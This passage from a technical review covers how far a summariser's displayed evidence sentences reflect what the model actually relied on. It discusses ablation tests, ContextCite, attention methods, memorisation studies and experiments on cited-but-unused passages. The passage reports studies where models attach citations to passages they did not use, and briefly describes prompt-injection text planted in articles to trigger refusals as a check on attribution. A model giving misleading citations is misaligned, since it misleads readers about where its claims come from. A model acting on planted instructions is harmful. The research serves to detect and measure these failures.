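Suppose that the extractor picks S2 and S3, and the abstractor gives the rescue a probability of 0.60. With S3 alone, the probability falls to 0.03, a drop of 3.0 in natural log probability. But if the tester deletes S2 from the report, the extractor picks S5 and S3, and the probability is 0.55, a drop of only 0.09. The abstractor relied heavily on S2, yet the system would have reported the rescue without it. The first figure is relevant to where the claim came from, and the second to whether it would have survived without S2.

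The second test can also detect sentences outside the extract that affected the summary by changing which sentences were extracted. For example, S4 might have led the extractor to pick S3. If the extractor is a prompted language model that can pick different sentences on each run, the tester has to run it repeatedly and average the probabilities.

In a hard bottleneck, the abstractor receives only the extracted sentences, so the sufficiency gap of the full extract is always zero, and removing the full extract is the same as the no-document control. The tests are therefore most useful for single sentences, or for systems that display only part of the abstractor's input.

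Some pipelines, such as Yuan and Zhang's, give the abstractor both the document and a list of extracted sentences, so each extracted sentence appears twice in the prompt. Deleting a sentence from only the list tests whether the list guided the model, while deleting it from both places tests whether the model needed the information. If the extracted sentences are highlighted in the document instead, the tester can make the same comparison by removing either the highlight or the highlighted text.

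### ContextCite

These tests start with evidence sentences and check them. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, works in the other direction. It takes a finished statement and searches the input for the sentences that led the model to produce it, so its results can serve as a standard for judging the sentences that a system displays. It works as follows:

1. Split the document into sentences and choose a statement from the model's response.
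2. Make a random version of the document by keeping each sentence with probability one half.
3. Calculate the probability *p* of the original statement given this version, and convert it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), its logit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for instance 32 times.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from which sentences were present.
6. Use each sentence's weight in the formula as its score.

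The logit is there because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while a linear formula can give any number. The formula is

predicted logit = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

where *d* is the number of sentences and *v*ⱼ is 1 if sentence *j* was present and 0 if it was absent. ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a method that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits a case where only a few sentences matter. Because of this sparsity, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the document's length.

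The ferry report shows why random removal handles duplicates better than removing one sentence at a time. If we ignore the small effects of the other sentences, the logit for the rescue is 0.41 when S2 and S5 are both present, 0.20 when one is present and −3.48 when neither is. Adding S2 therefore raises the logit by 0.20 if S5 is already there and by 3.68 if it isn't. Random removal produces both situations about equally often, so an ordinary linear fit gives S2 the average, 1.94, and S5 the same. LASSO would shrink these weights somewhat. Removing one sentence at a time measures only the 0.20 effect, because the other sentence is always present.

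*Shapley values* share credit similarly, by averaging a sentence's contribution over every order in which the sentences could be added to the input. The ferry's two duplicates would each get 1.5, half of their joint drop of 3.0. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives an example where removing one item at a time fails because of redundancy, and uses Shapley values instead. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values, and found that ContextCite identified more influential sentences, especially with few ablations.

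### What ContextCite found on news summaries

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures to judge the scores. One, the top-*k* log-probability drop, is the comprehensiveness of the *k* highest-scoring sentences, with *k* set to 1, 3 or 5. A method does well if removing those sentences makes the original statement much less probable.

The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores together. For a set of new random ablations, it adds up the scores of the sentences that remain and compares the totals with the actual probabilities:

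LDS = *ρ*(actual probabilities, summed scores)

Here *ρ* is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the ablations are in the same order in both lists and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The summarisation test used up to 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles, which averaged 32 sentences each. Two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, summarised each article in up to three sentences, and ContextCite analysed each summary sentence separately. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the alternatives on both measures. One alternative was to remove one sentence at a time, which takes about as much computation on an article of average length. Another was to choose the source sentences most similar in meaning to the summary sentence, as many systems do to attach evidence afterwards, but on this test similarity was a worse guide to what the model had relied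 on.

Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. A system that displays the most-attended sentences could therefore give good explanations with one model and poor ones with another, and users couldn't tell from the display which they were getting. ContextCite also did better than the alternatives in a smaller evaluation on Llama-3-70B, so the method isn't limited to very small models, though results from 2024 models are weak evidence about 2026 models.

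Cohen-Wang and colleagues also report that few source sentences matter for any one statement, even in long articles. Their analysis counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone at least doubled or halved the statement's probability. Neither S2 nor S5 would count, since removing either one lowers the probability only from 0.60 to 0.55. More sentences could therefore contribute to a statement than the analysis suggests. News articles do repeat information, and in one of the paper's examples, three sentences report the arrest of a gambling company's director.

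Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, is a useful check because the cause is known in advance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted text in Wikipedia articles to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise them. For the 22 articles where this worked, ContextCite ranked the planted text first 85% of the time. For a different attack on Llama-3-8B, it did so in 90 of 91 cases.

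In one of the misses, which involved an article about Tupper Lake in New York, ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. Phi-3-mini refused to discuss that subject even without the planted text, so ContextCite had apparently found a real cause that the researchers hadn't intended.

### Cheaper methods and weaker evidence

The ContextCite paper estimates that its method, with 32 ablations, takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the original response. The ablations can run in parallel, and the same set can be used for every sentence of the summary, but the method is still too expensive for many products.

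Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, made it much cheaper to remove sentences one at a time. Their score for a sentence is its individual comprehensiveness, the drop in the log-probability of the response when that sentence is missing. They save computation in three main ways:

- The model reuses its calculations for the text before the missing sentence. This made the process about 1.6 times faster in practice.
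- The program removes whole paragraphs first, then tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most.
- A smaller model from the same family estimates the effects for the larger one. On a question-answering dataset, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. Even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88.

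Together, these methods can be more than 300 times faster than the full calculation. But Liu and colleagues tested them only on question answering, and they judged accuracy by how closely the methods matched the larger model's one-at-a-time scores. A method that matched those scores perfectly would still score S2 and S5 low.

The paragraph method also assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph roughly equals the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences. In Liu and colleagues' data, the correlation between the two was 0.97. But if S2 and S5 were in the same paragraph, the sum would be 0.18, while removing the whole paragraph would have an effect of 3.0. A program that checked for this mismatch could use it as a warning that the paragraph contains duplicates.

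Attention takes even less computation, because the model calculates the weights anyway. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced a method called AT2 that makes it more reliable. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some indicate what the model uses better than others. AT2 runs ablations on 2,000 training examples to learn how much to count each head, and can then score new examples without further ablations. Averaged over several tasks, including CNN/DailyMail, it performed about as well as running many ablations on each example. This held for both Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, even though simply averaging the heads worked badly on the Phi model. Attention can therefore replace ablation on new examples, but only after ablations have shown which heads are reliable for that model.

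*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents ClinTrace, a system for medical summaries, but does not test whether the summaries depend on the sentences it cites. ClinTrace averages the attention weights over all layers and heads, assigns each generated word to the source sentence with the most attention, and cites the sentences that have enough words assigned to them. It was tested on radiology reports and conversations between doctors and patients, with the general model Qwen3-8B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. Its citations matched the source sentences that Claude Opus 4.6 chose as support for each part of a summary, with F1 scores between 88 and 97. Asking the models to name their own sources gave scores between 29 and 42, close to random choice.

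Those scores measure whether the cited sentences support the summary. Yan and colleagues did not remove the cited sentences to see whether the summaries changed, and they describe attention-based attribution as "correlational, not causal". Plain averaging failed on the Phi models, so its success at finding supporting sentences in medical text doesn't establish that it finds the ones the model relied on. The method may still help a doctor check a summary.

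MIRAGE, introduced in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), combines an ablation with gradients. It first compares the model's predictions for each word with and without the retrieved documents. If they differ enough, the word depends on the documents. MIRAGE then finds the word the model would have preferred without them, and uses gradients to trace the choice between the two words to the input tokens. A gradient measures how much a tiny change in the representation of each token would affect that choice. The first step would be useful for summaries, because it could separate words like "known" in the ferry summary from words the model would have written anyway.

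Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on question answering with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its citations agreed with people's judgements of support about as often as a specialised support-checking model did. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that MIRAGE can mislead the reader by citing several documents for repeated information.

An example from Qi and colleagues shows the trouble with using support as the standard. A model wrongly claimed that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, whereas a retrieved document says the code stops an alarm that has already started. MIRAGE gave no citation for the claim, and they count this as correct because the document doesn't support it. But the model may well have misread that document. If so, a faithful explanation should point to it. Removing the document and scoring the claim again would have helped to show whether the claim depended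 on it.

### Objections to ablation

Removing sentences can produce unnatural documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. The statement's probability might then fall because the text's meaning has changed, even if the model didn't rely on where Charlie lives. Zheng and colleagues' objection that a model may behave arbitrarily on fragments also applies.

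Some evidence suggests that this problem is manageable. Xu and Durrett found that BART worked well with little or no input, and their comparison of methods gave similar results whether they removed complete sentences or used scattered words. But BART is an old model, and these results don't rule out trouble in individual cases. The random-sentence control helps because it shows how much damage gaps do in general. A tester can also replace pronouns with names before starting. Content edits avoid most of the difficulty because the edited document still reads naturally.

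Scoring a fixed text also differs from asking for a new one, because the original wording can become less probable even when the model would still make the same claim. The score can therefore overstate how much the claim depends on a source sentence. It can also understate that dependence when an earlier part of the summary supplies the same information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a response that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second statement may seem to depend on no source sentence because the model can calculate the age from the first.

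Regenerating the summary solves both problems, because the new text shows whether the claim still appears and the model no longer has its old sentences as context. But someone then has to judge whether two differently worded summaries make the same claim, and random variation can hide small effects. Fixed-text scoring is better for finding sentences that may matter, and regeneration is a good way to confirm the important cases. A tester who uses fixed text can still deal with the earlier sentences by scoring the whole summary as one unit.

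Another weakness of ContextCite's linear formula is that it assumes each sentence adds the same amount whatever other sentences are present. For the ferry's rescue claim, the best linear fit predicts a probability of 0.78 with both S2 and S5, 0.34 with one and 0.07 with neither. The actual values are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.03. The fit correctly gives both sentences high scores, but it wrongly predicts that removing one of them would sharply lower the probability.

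Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear assumption to fail when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest holding back some ablations and checking the scores on them, for instance with the linear datamodeling score. In the ferry case, that score would not reveal the problem, because it measures rank correlation and the fit puts the situations in the right order, which gives a correlation of 1. Comparing the predicted probabilities with the actual ones would reveal the error.

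Other methods include interactions explicitly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula with terms for combinations of inputs, such as "never" and "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress", which are positive only as a pair. It assumes that few combinations matter and chooses ablations that can find them without testing every combination. On long inputs, it predicted the effects of ablation up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. A more efficient version, *ProxySPEX* (2025), calls an interaction redundant if the inputs' joint influence is less than the sum of their separate influences. S2 and S5 are redundant in this sense, since either alone raises the logit by 3.68 but together they raise it by only 3.88.

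Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on sentiment and question answering, not on summaries. Finding interactions also takes more ablations. One comparison in *ProxySPEX* used 8*n* log₂(*n*) ablations for *n* inputs, which would be 1,280 for a 32-sentence article, compared with ContextCite's 32. For a summary, it may be enough to fit the linear formula first and then test every combination of the top few sentences.

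Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities these methods require. A tester can instead generate new summaries and measure how similar they are to the original, as Kang and colleagues mention. Counting how often the claim appears is easier to interpret than similarity, but it can take many runs. If the rescue claim appeared as often as the ferry probabilities suggest, ten summaries generated with S2 and S5 and ten with both removed would usually show the difference between 60% and 3%. Distinguishing 60% from 55% reliably would take about 1,500 of each.

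AttriBoT suggests another solution: using an open model to score the closed model's text. However, Liu and colleagues have only shown that this works between models of the same family. A model from another family may have learned different facts in training and so need the document for different claims. Content edits are the most practical test for a closed model because they require only the finished text.

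### Tests of a summariser's own extracts

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured sufficiency or comprehensiveness for the sentences a summariser itself extracted and presented as evidence, though several came close.

In *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had models list important sentences from a long document, then write a summary from the document and the list, with instructions to use only the listed content. They also tried lists chosen by ContextCite. With Qwen3-8B on a collection of government reports, summaries based on the model's own list scored 65.7 for consistency on SummaC, compared with 56.3 for ContextCite's list and 48.0 when the model was simply asked for a summary.

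The document was the same each time, so the list as a whole probably influenced the summaries. But Du and colleagues were comparing ways to write better summaries and did not remove the listed sentences and score the original summary again. Their results therefore don't show which listed sentences any summary sentence relied on. The model's own lists also sometimes reworded or combined source sentences, which would make them harder to test by deletion.

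*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) has models extract evidence for their summaries, and scores how relevant the evidence is to the sentences that cite it and how consistent it is with them. Both scores compare texts, so they don't test whether the summary depends on the evidence. B and colleagues removed source sentences, starting with those that had the least bearing on the summary, but they scored the result with SummaC rather than the summariser's own probabilities. Their experiment therefore tested only whether the source sentences support the summary, not whether the summariser relied on them.

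The missing experiment would not be difficult to run on an open model. In Du and colleagues' set-up, one would delete the listed sentences from both the list and the document, calculate the probability the model assigns to the original summary, and do the same for random sets of sentences of equal length.

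## How much of a summary can be traced to single source sentences?

Showing one source sentence beside each claim works well only if most claims come from a single sentence. Xu and Durrett tested this word by word in 2021, in what is still the closest study of what an abstractor's words depend on. They had two versions of BART-large, one trained on XSum and one on CNN/DailyMail, summarise news articles, then examined how the model chose each token. BART read whole articles and had no extractor, so the results show the most that source sentences could explain as evidence, leaving out any signals hidden in an extractor's choices.

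### Four predictions for each word

Xu and Durrett compared four runs. In every run, the model receives the summary written so far, but the runs differ in how the model was trained and how much of the article it receives.

| Run | Training | What it reads of the article |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | General text only (pretraining) | Nothing |
| Summariser without the article | Pretraining, then articles with summaries (fine-tuning) | Nothing |
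| Summariser with part of the article | Same | Selected sentences or words |
| Full summariser | Same | Everything |

Each run gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. To compare two runs *P* and *Q*, Xu and Durrett add up the differences:

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

This L1 distance is 0 if the runs agree completely and 2 if they have no likely token in common. If the full summariser gives "fault" a probability of 0.9 and "failure" 0.1, while the summariser without the article gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Xu and Durrett rejected the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence because it was unstable with such a large vocabulary.

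They then placed every token on a square map. One axis is the full summariser's distance from the language model alone, and the other is its distance from the summariser without the article. Different regions of the map correspond to different "generation modes".

| Mode | Distance from the language model alone | Distance from the summariser without the article | Share of XSum tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
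| Needs the article | Over 0.5 | Over 0.5 | 69.6% |
| Predictable from language alone | Under 0.5 | Under 0.5 | 17.6% |
| Pretraining memory | Under 0.5 | Over 1.5 | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning memory | Over 1.5 | Under 0.5 | 2.1% |

The remaining 8% or so fall between these regions. Xu and Durrett drew the boundaries by eye, but report that moving them has little effect because most tokens lie in the corners or along the edges.

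### Words the model can predict without the article

About 18% of the tokens were predictable from language alone, but much less than 18% of the content lacks a source. Half of these tokens are prepositions and determiners, which don't need a source sentence. Another 13.5% are nouns, some of which are easy to predict, such as "Nations" after "United".

In one example involving names, a BART summary reports that David Cameron urged Londoners to vote Conservative in the mayoral election, saying Labour's Sadiq Khan was "Jeremy Corbyn's man". The table shows the probability the summariser assigned to four of these words, given the summary so far.

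| Word | Without the article | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| Cameron | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| mayoral | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Sadiq (first token) | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Khan | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The model needed the article to predict "Sadiq", but could then predict "Khan" without it. Masking the word "Khan" in the article cut the probability of "Sadiq" from 0.97 to 0.38, so the whole name depends on the article, and a sentence mentioning Mr Khan would be reasonable evidence for it. A tester who scored only the surname would wrongly conclude that the name had no source, so scoring whole names or claims is safer.

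The name "Cameron" poses a different complication, because the part of the article that Xu and Durrett quote refers only to "the prime minister". When the summariser was shown only the word "minister" from the article, the probability of "Cameron" rose from 0.01 to 0.90. The article evidently supplied the fact that the prime minister was speaking, and training supplied his name. A sentence about the prime minister is the right evidence to display, but it explains only part of why the model chose "Cameron".

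Some phrases in a summary come from the training summaries. "In our series of letters from African journalists" opens 0.5% of the summaries in XSum, and "from" follows "letters" 49.4% of the time in its training summaries, compared with 2.6% in CNN/DailyMail. Something in the article presumably prompted BART to start the phrase, but no source sentence explains why it continued in those words.

The mode that Xu and Durrett attribute to pretraining is harder to interpret. The language model alone gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99 as the next word after "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie". The summariser predicted "Minogue" without the article and "Jenner" with it. Xu and Durrett suspect that BART had memorised some articles and summaries in pretraining. They found 4.46% of the CNN/DailyMail test examples in a public collection of web text from spring 2015, but could not check exactly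 what each model had trained on.

The summariser is the same network with and without the article, so only the article can have changed its prediction from "Minogue" to "Jenner". By the ablation test, it therefore relied on the article for this word, even though memorisation may well explain why the language model also predicted the word correctly. Adding such tokens to those that need the article brings the total to about 72% of tokens on XSum. The summariser could predict about 20% without the article.

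### Words that one sentence can restore

Xu and Durrett tested whether single sentences are enough by giving the summariser one sentence of the article at a time and recording the probability it assigned to the token it had originally chosen. They kept the highest probability across the sentences.

| Probability given the best single sentence | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 0.69 | 0.95 |
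| Median | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Third quartile | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For three quarters of the CNN/DailyMail tokens, a single source sentence was enough to make the chosen token at least 95% probable. Xu and Durrett observe that BART was often copying on this dataset. XSum summaries are reworded much more, but a single sentence was usually enough there too. This is encouraging for systems that display source sentences, and it fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that few sentences matter for any one statement.

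Highlighting a handful of words would work less well. Xu and Durrett compared several ways of picking the most important words for XSum tokens that need the article. Given only the 16 tokens picked by the best method, the summariser assigned the original token a geometric mean probability of about 12%, compared with about 40% given the full article and 1% given none of it.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the quartiles in the single-sentence results cover all tokens or only those that need the article. If they cover all tokens, words like "Khan" raise the figures, because any sentence would give "Khan" a high probability. Like any test of sufficiency, the probe also cannot tell duplicates apart.

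The best source sentence can also change from one word to the next. In the ferry summary, "steering" could come from S3, "known" from S4 and "rescued" from S5, so the whole claim needs three source sentences. *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (2024) gives an idea of how common this is. On average, a summary sentence in its 834-sentence test set combines 2.7 propositions from the source documents. These form about 1.6 clusters of roughly 1.7 propositions each. Many summary sentences therefore combine different pieces of information, and the sources often state the same piece more than once, as S2 and S5 do.

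### Words that need more than one sentence

Sometimes no single source sentence is enough for the model to predict even one word of the summary. Xu and Durrett looked for sentence fusion, where a model combines information from different sentences. They took tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.5 even with the best single sentence, then tried every pair of sentences in the article. They counted a case as fusion if some pair raised the probability by at least 0.5 over any sentence alone. This happened in 16.7% of cases on CNN/DailyMail and 6.0% on XSum.

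The paper does not say exactly what these are percentages of, but they are most naturally read as shares of the difficult tokens, those below 0.5. The quartiles show that fewer than a quarter of tokens were that difficult, so fusion of two sentences would account for less than 4.2% of tokens on CNN/DailyMail and less than 1.5% on XSum. Most of the difficult tokens did not meet the test for fusion. Some may need three or more sentences, and others may be words that even the full summariser predicted with low confidence.

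Most of the fusion cases that Xu and Durrett inspected occurred near the start of a summary, before its subject was settled. Two source sentences on the same subject can together make the model more likely to write about it, without contributing separate facts. Some of the other cases were closer to the usual idea of fusion, in which the model combines facts from different sentences, and others required the model to identify the person a pronoun or description referred to.

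One XSum article reports that a cyclist called Atherton had won every race of the season. BART's summary says she won the "UCI Mountain Bike World Cup", although the article text given to the model didn't include "UCI", the initials of cycling's governing body. BART gave "UCI" a probability of 0.09 when its input was a sentence about the World Cup, 0.16 when it was one about her final race, and 0.71 when it was both.

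A system that scored these two sentences separately would probably reject both. Neither sentence states the name, so the faithful explanation is the pair together with the model's knowledge of cycling. The same summary gives the cyclist's first name as Laura, which appears in none of the quoted sentences. The champion was Rachel Atherton, so one of the model's additions was right and the other was wrong.

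In another example, one sentence describes the medals that the rider Charlotte Dujardin won with her horse Valegro, and the next says that the coming Olympics will be the horse's last. BART combined them into a summary saying that Dujardin was retiring. A reader shown only the second sentence could see the mistake, but would also need the first, which mentions Dujardin, to see how it probably arose.

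Fusion also complicates methods that treat scattered attention as a warning sign. Yan and colleagues suggest that when a generated sentence's attention is spread over many source sentences, the model may be writing without clear support. That may often be true, but a sentence that properly combines facts from three source sentences could produce the same pattern.

### When memory and the document agree

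A word that the model can predict without the article might still have come from the article. Xu and Durrett accept that the full summariser could work differently internally from the stripped-down version, even when both predict the same word. In that case, the model's memory and the article are duplicates, like S2 and S5, and the model can still predict the word from memory when the article is removed.

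Changing the article can show whether a detail in the summary came from the article or from the model's memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this for question answering with five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They took a number, often a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, changed it throughout the passages, and checked whether the model's new answer used the changed number or repeated the original from memory.

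For 220 of the claims, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original number without any passages. When the passages changed, its answers matched the changed passages in 191 of those 220 cases, or 87%. A model's ability to predict "Khan" without the article is therefore weak evidence that it didn't use the article, at least for newer models answering factual questions.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify, without editing the passages, which claims came from the model's memory. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages. Guessing would score 0.5. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages, much as Xu and Durrett had done, scored about 0.79. The same comparison over the whole sentence scored about 0.70 at best, because most words in a sentence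 don't indicate where the number came from. ContextCite, which they tried on only one model, scored 0.51. They attribute this score to duplicates in memory or in other passages.

When the passages were present, the probabilities the model gave to its output carried no usable information about where the number came from. Its internal state might carry more. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal representations. Their main probe combines the representations from all layers and estimates the probability that an answer came from memory:

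*p*(memory) = σ(*w* · Σₗ *α*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*)

Here *h*ₗ is the representation in layer *l*, *α*ₗ is that layer's learned weight, and σ turns the total into a probability.

To train the probes, Brink and colleagues needed examples where the model could use only its memory or only a passage. They tested whether a model could name a person, place or other entity without reading a Wikipedia passage about it. They removed the name from the passage if it could, so that the model had to remember it, and otherwise left the name in for the model to read. The main probe had an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and it also worked well on two question-answering datasets. Classifiers that read only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording helps predict which source the model used but doesn't account for most of the probe's performance.

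When both memory and the passage contained the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. This is close to the 87% from Abbas and colleagues' edits, but it is weaker evidence because nobody knew the true source in these cases. In training, every answer that came from the passage was also present in the prompt, so the probe may partly detect whether the answer is available to copy. Brink and colleagues tested for this by placing the right answer in an unrelated paragraph. The main probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.54. The main probe seems to detect something about the source, but the presence of the answer can cause it to make errors.

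Nobody appears to have tried these probes on evidence sentences for summaries. The probes detect whether an answer came from the document or from the model's memory, but not which sentence it came from. Brink and colleagues report that the probes work poorly when the answer has no clear name to examine, so a claim such as "a known steering fault" would be difficult.

### Summaries from newer models

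Newer models have memorised far more text than BART, and may be able to summarise famous texts without the source. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write ten summaries of each of 25 classic books, five from the full text and five from only the title and author. The same two models then compared the two kinds of summary in pairs and judged which was more complete. They rated the full-text summaries more complete on average, but rated those written from memory more complete for some books, including *Ulysses* in most conditions.

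The judges assessed completeness, not accuracy, and some of Gemini's full-text summaries of the *Divine Comedy* were unfinished, so the summaries from memory compared well partly because the models summarised the full text poorly. The prompt for the full-text summaries also forbade prior knowledge, and the comparison can't show whether the models followed this instruction. But a model that can summarise *Hamlet* from memory could easily write a claim without using the lines that a system displays as its source.

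*End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025) reports that, in a similar test on books and film scripts, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o scored worse with the complete document than with only the title and year. The paper infers that both models probably rely on memorised content instead of processing long inputs effectively. The scores show that the models can summarise from memory, but if adding the document made the summaries worse, the document must have influenced them.

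Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) studied shorter texts in *Lost-in-the-Later*. They gave six models up to 50 short sentences from Wikipedia and asked them to use the information to describe the topic. They then split each answer into separate facts and used an automatic checker to see which facts the supplied text supported. In English, the share of supported facts levelled off at about 70% to 75% for most models, but at only about 55% for the reasoning models o3 and Qwen3-235B. Unsupported facts became more common towards the end of an answer.

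The resemblance to BART's 69.6% is a coincidence. Tao and colleagues measured support for facts, whereas the BART figure measures reliance for tokens, and their question, unlike a request for a summary, leaves room for outside knowledge. They came closer to measuring reliance in a smaller test, where they swapped names to make every supplied sentence false. GPT-4o's figure fell only from 72% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 76% to 65%. The models are unlikely to have learned these false facts in training, so most of the matching statements must have come from the text.

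Some researchers already run most of Xu and Durrett's comparison on larger models, but for another purpose. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SARA*, combine three predictions for each word as the model writes:

(1 + *a*)[*b* × prediction from the article + *c* × prediction from key sentences] − *a* × prediction without the article

A separate extractor picks the key sentences, and a small network sets the weights *a*, *b* and *c* for every word. Subtracting the third prediction makes words that the model would have written anyway less likely. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on CNN/DailyMail, this raised an automatic factuality score from 91.3 to 94.0. Liu and colleagues used the comparison to improve summaries but did not report how many words depended on the key sentences.

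No study appears to have repeated Xu and Durrett's map, single-sentence probe or search for pairs on a model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers could do this with an open model, especially one with versions available from before and after instruction training, which could stand in for the two versions of BART. The results would need careful interpretation. More words would look predictable without the article, even if the model relied on it as much as BART did, because newer models contain more knowledge and the earlier sentences of a longer summary make later words easier to predict.

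## Do models cite passages they did not use?

Researchers have mostly measured post-rationalisation in question answering, where a system searches a collection for relevant passages and a model writes an answer that cites them by number. These citations serve the same purpose as evidence sentences beside a summary, so the results are relevant to summarisers that read a whole document and cite as they write.

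Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the cited document had a causal effect on the claim. They derive two testable conditions from this. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or arrive at it another way. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations as long as the answer stays the same. They tested the second condition and left the first for later work.

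### Planting a phrase in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues used Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to give answers with citations. The questions came from real users, and Wikipedia contains the answers. The experiment had five steps:

1. Give the model a question and five passages. Command-R+ predicts which passages are relevant and which it will cite, writes an answer without citations, then writes it again with them.
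2. Take a phrase to which the model attached a citation. These phrases were typically about four tokens long, such as "Carl Weathers" in an answer about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.
3. Append the phrase to another passage. In this example, "Carl Weathers" went on the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
4. Ask the question again with the altered passage among the documents.
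5. If the phrase appears in the new answer, check whether the model cites the altered passage for it.

| Passage that received the phrase | Answers tested | Phrase appeared again | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from an unrelated search | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Predicted to be relevant, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

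The 57% is the rate in one planted condition, counting only the answers in which the phrase reappeared. It doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract describes it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. In the *Rocky* example, the model cited the Nixon passage alongside the two passages it had cited before, and those two citations may have been faithful. Command-R+ cited about three documents per statement on average, so it may have taken little to make it add another.

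An altered passage might also have become a real source for the claim. To check this, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered passage it had cited. The model produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it received passages it had originally cited. Most of the altered passages therefore probably didn't contain enough to produce the claim. But the comparison is noisy, since the model usually failed to reproduce the phrase even from the original passages. Wallat and colleagues had expected the model to almost never produce the phrase from the altered passages, and suggest that it may have answered from memory or taken the planted phrase as a hint.

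### A stricter version of the test

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

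When the phrase was added to a passage the model had not cited, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three question sets that use Wikipedia. On a fourth set, which uses other web pages and produces longer answers, it moved in only 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences lowered the rate, and they warn against treating a figure from one dataset as a property of the model.

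They also added a control without the planted words. For passages already in the prompt, the control rate is zero by design, because deleting the words restores the original prompt and the model repeats its original answer. The control matters more when the model had already cited the altered passage for a different sentence. If citations to that passage count anywhere in the new answer, the model seems to fail in 79% to 90% of cases, but it had cited the passage in every case before the alteration. Counting only citations on the matching sentence gives 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues looked at citations for the particular phrase, so earlier citations for other sentences don't explain their 55%.

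Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model did no better. Their training rewarded correct answers regardless of whether a citation pointed to the passage the model had used.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model might cite the altered passage in a clumsy attempt to follow its instructions, since it was told to answer from the passages and the planted passage does contain the words of the claim. The test also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in the Ledger article both times, then attached the citation to a passage with matching words. Even so, the citation would mislead a reader who took it as a record of where the answer came from.

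### What triggers a citation inside the model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching to examine the internal computation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each layer of a model computes numbers, called activations, for every token in a text. The researchers ran the model on two prompts that differed in one respect, copied some activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match the run the activations came from.

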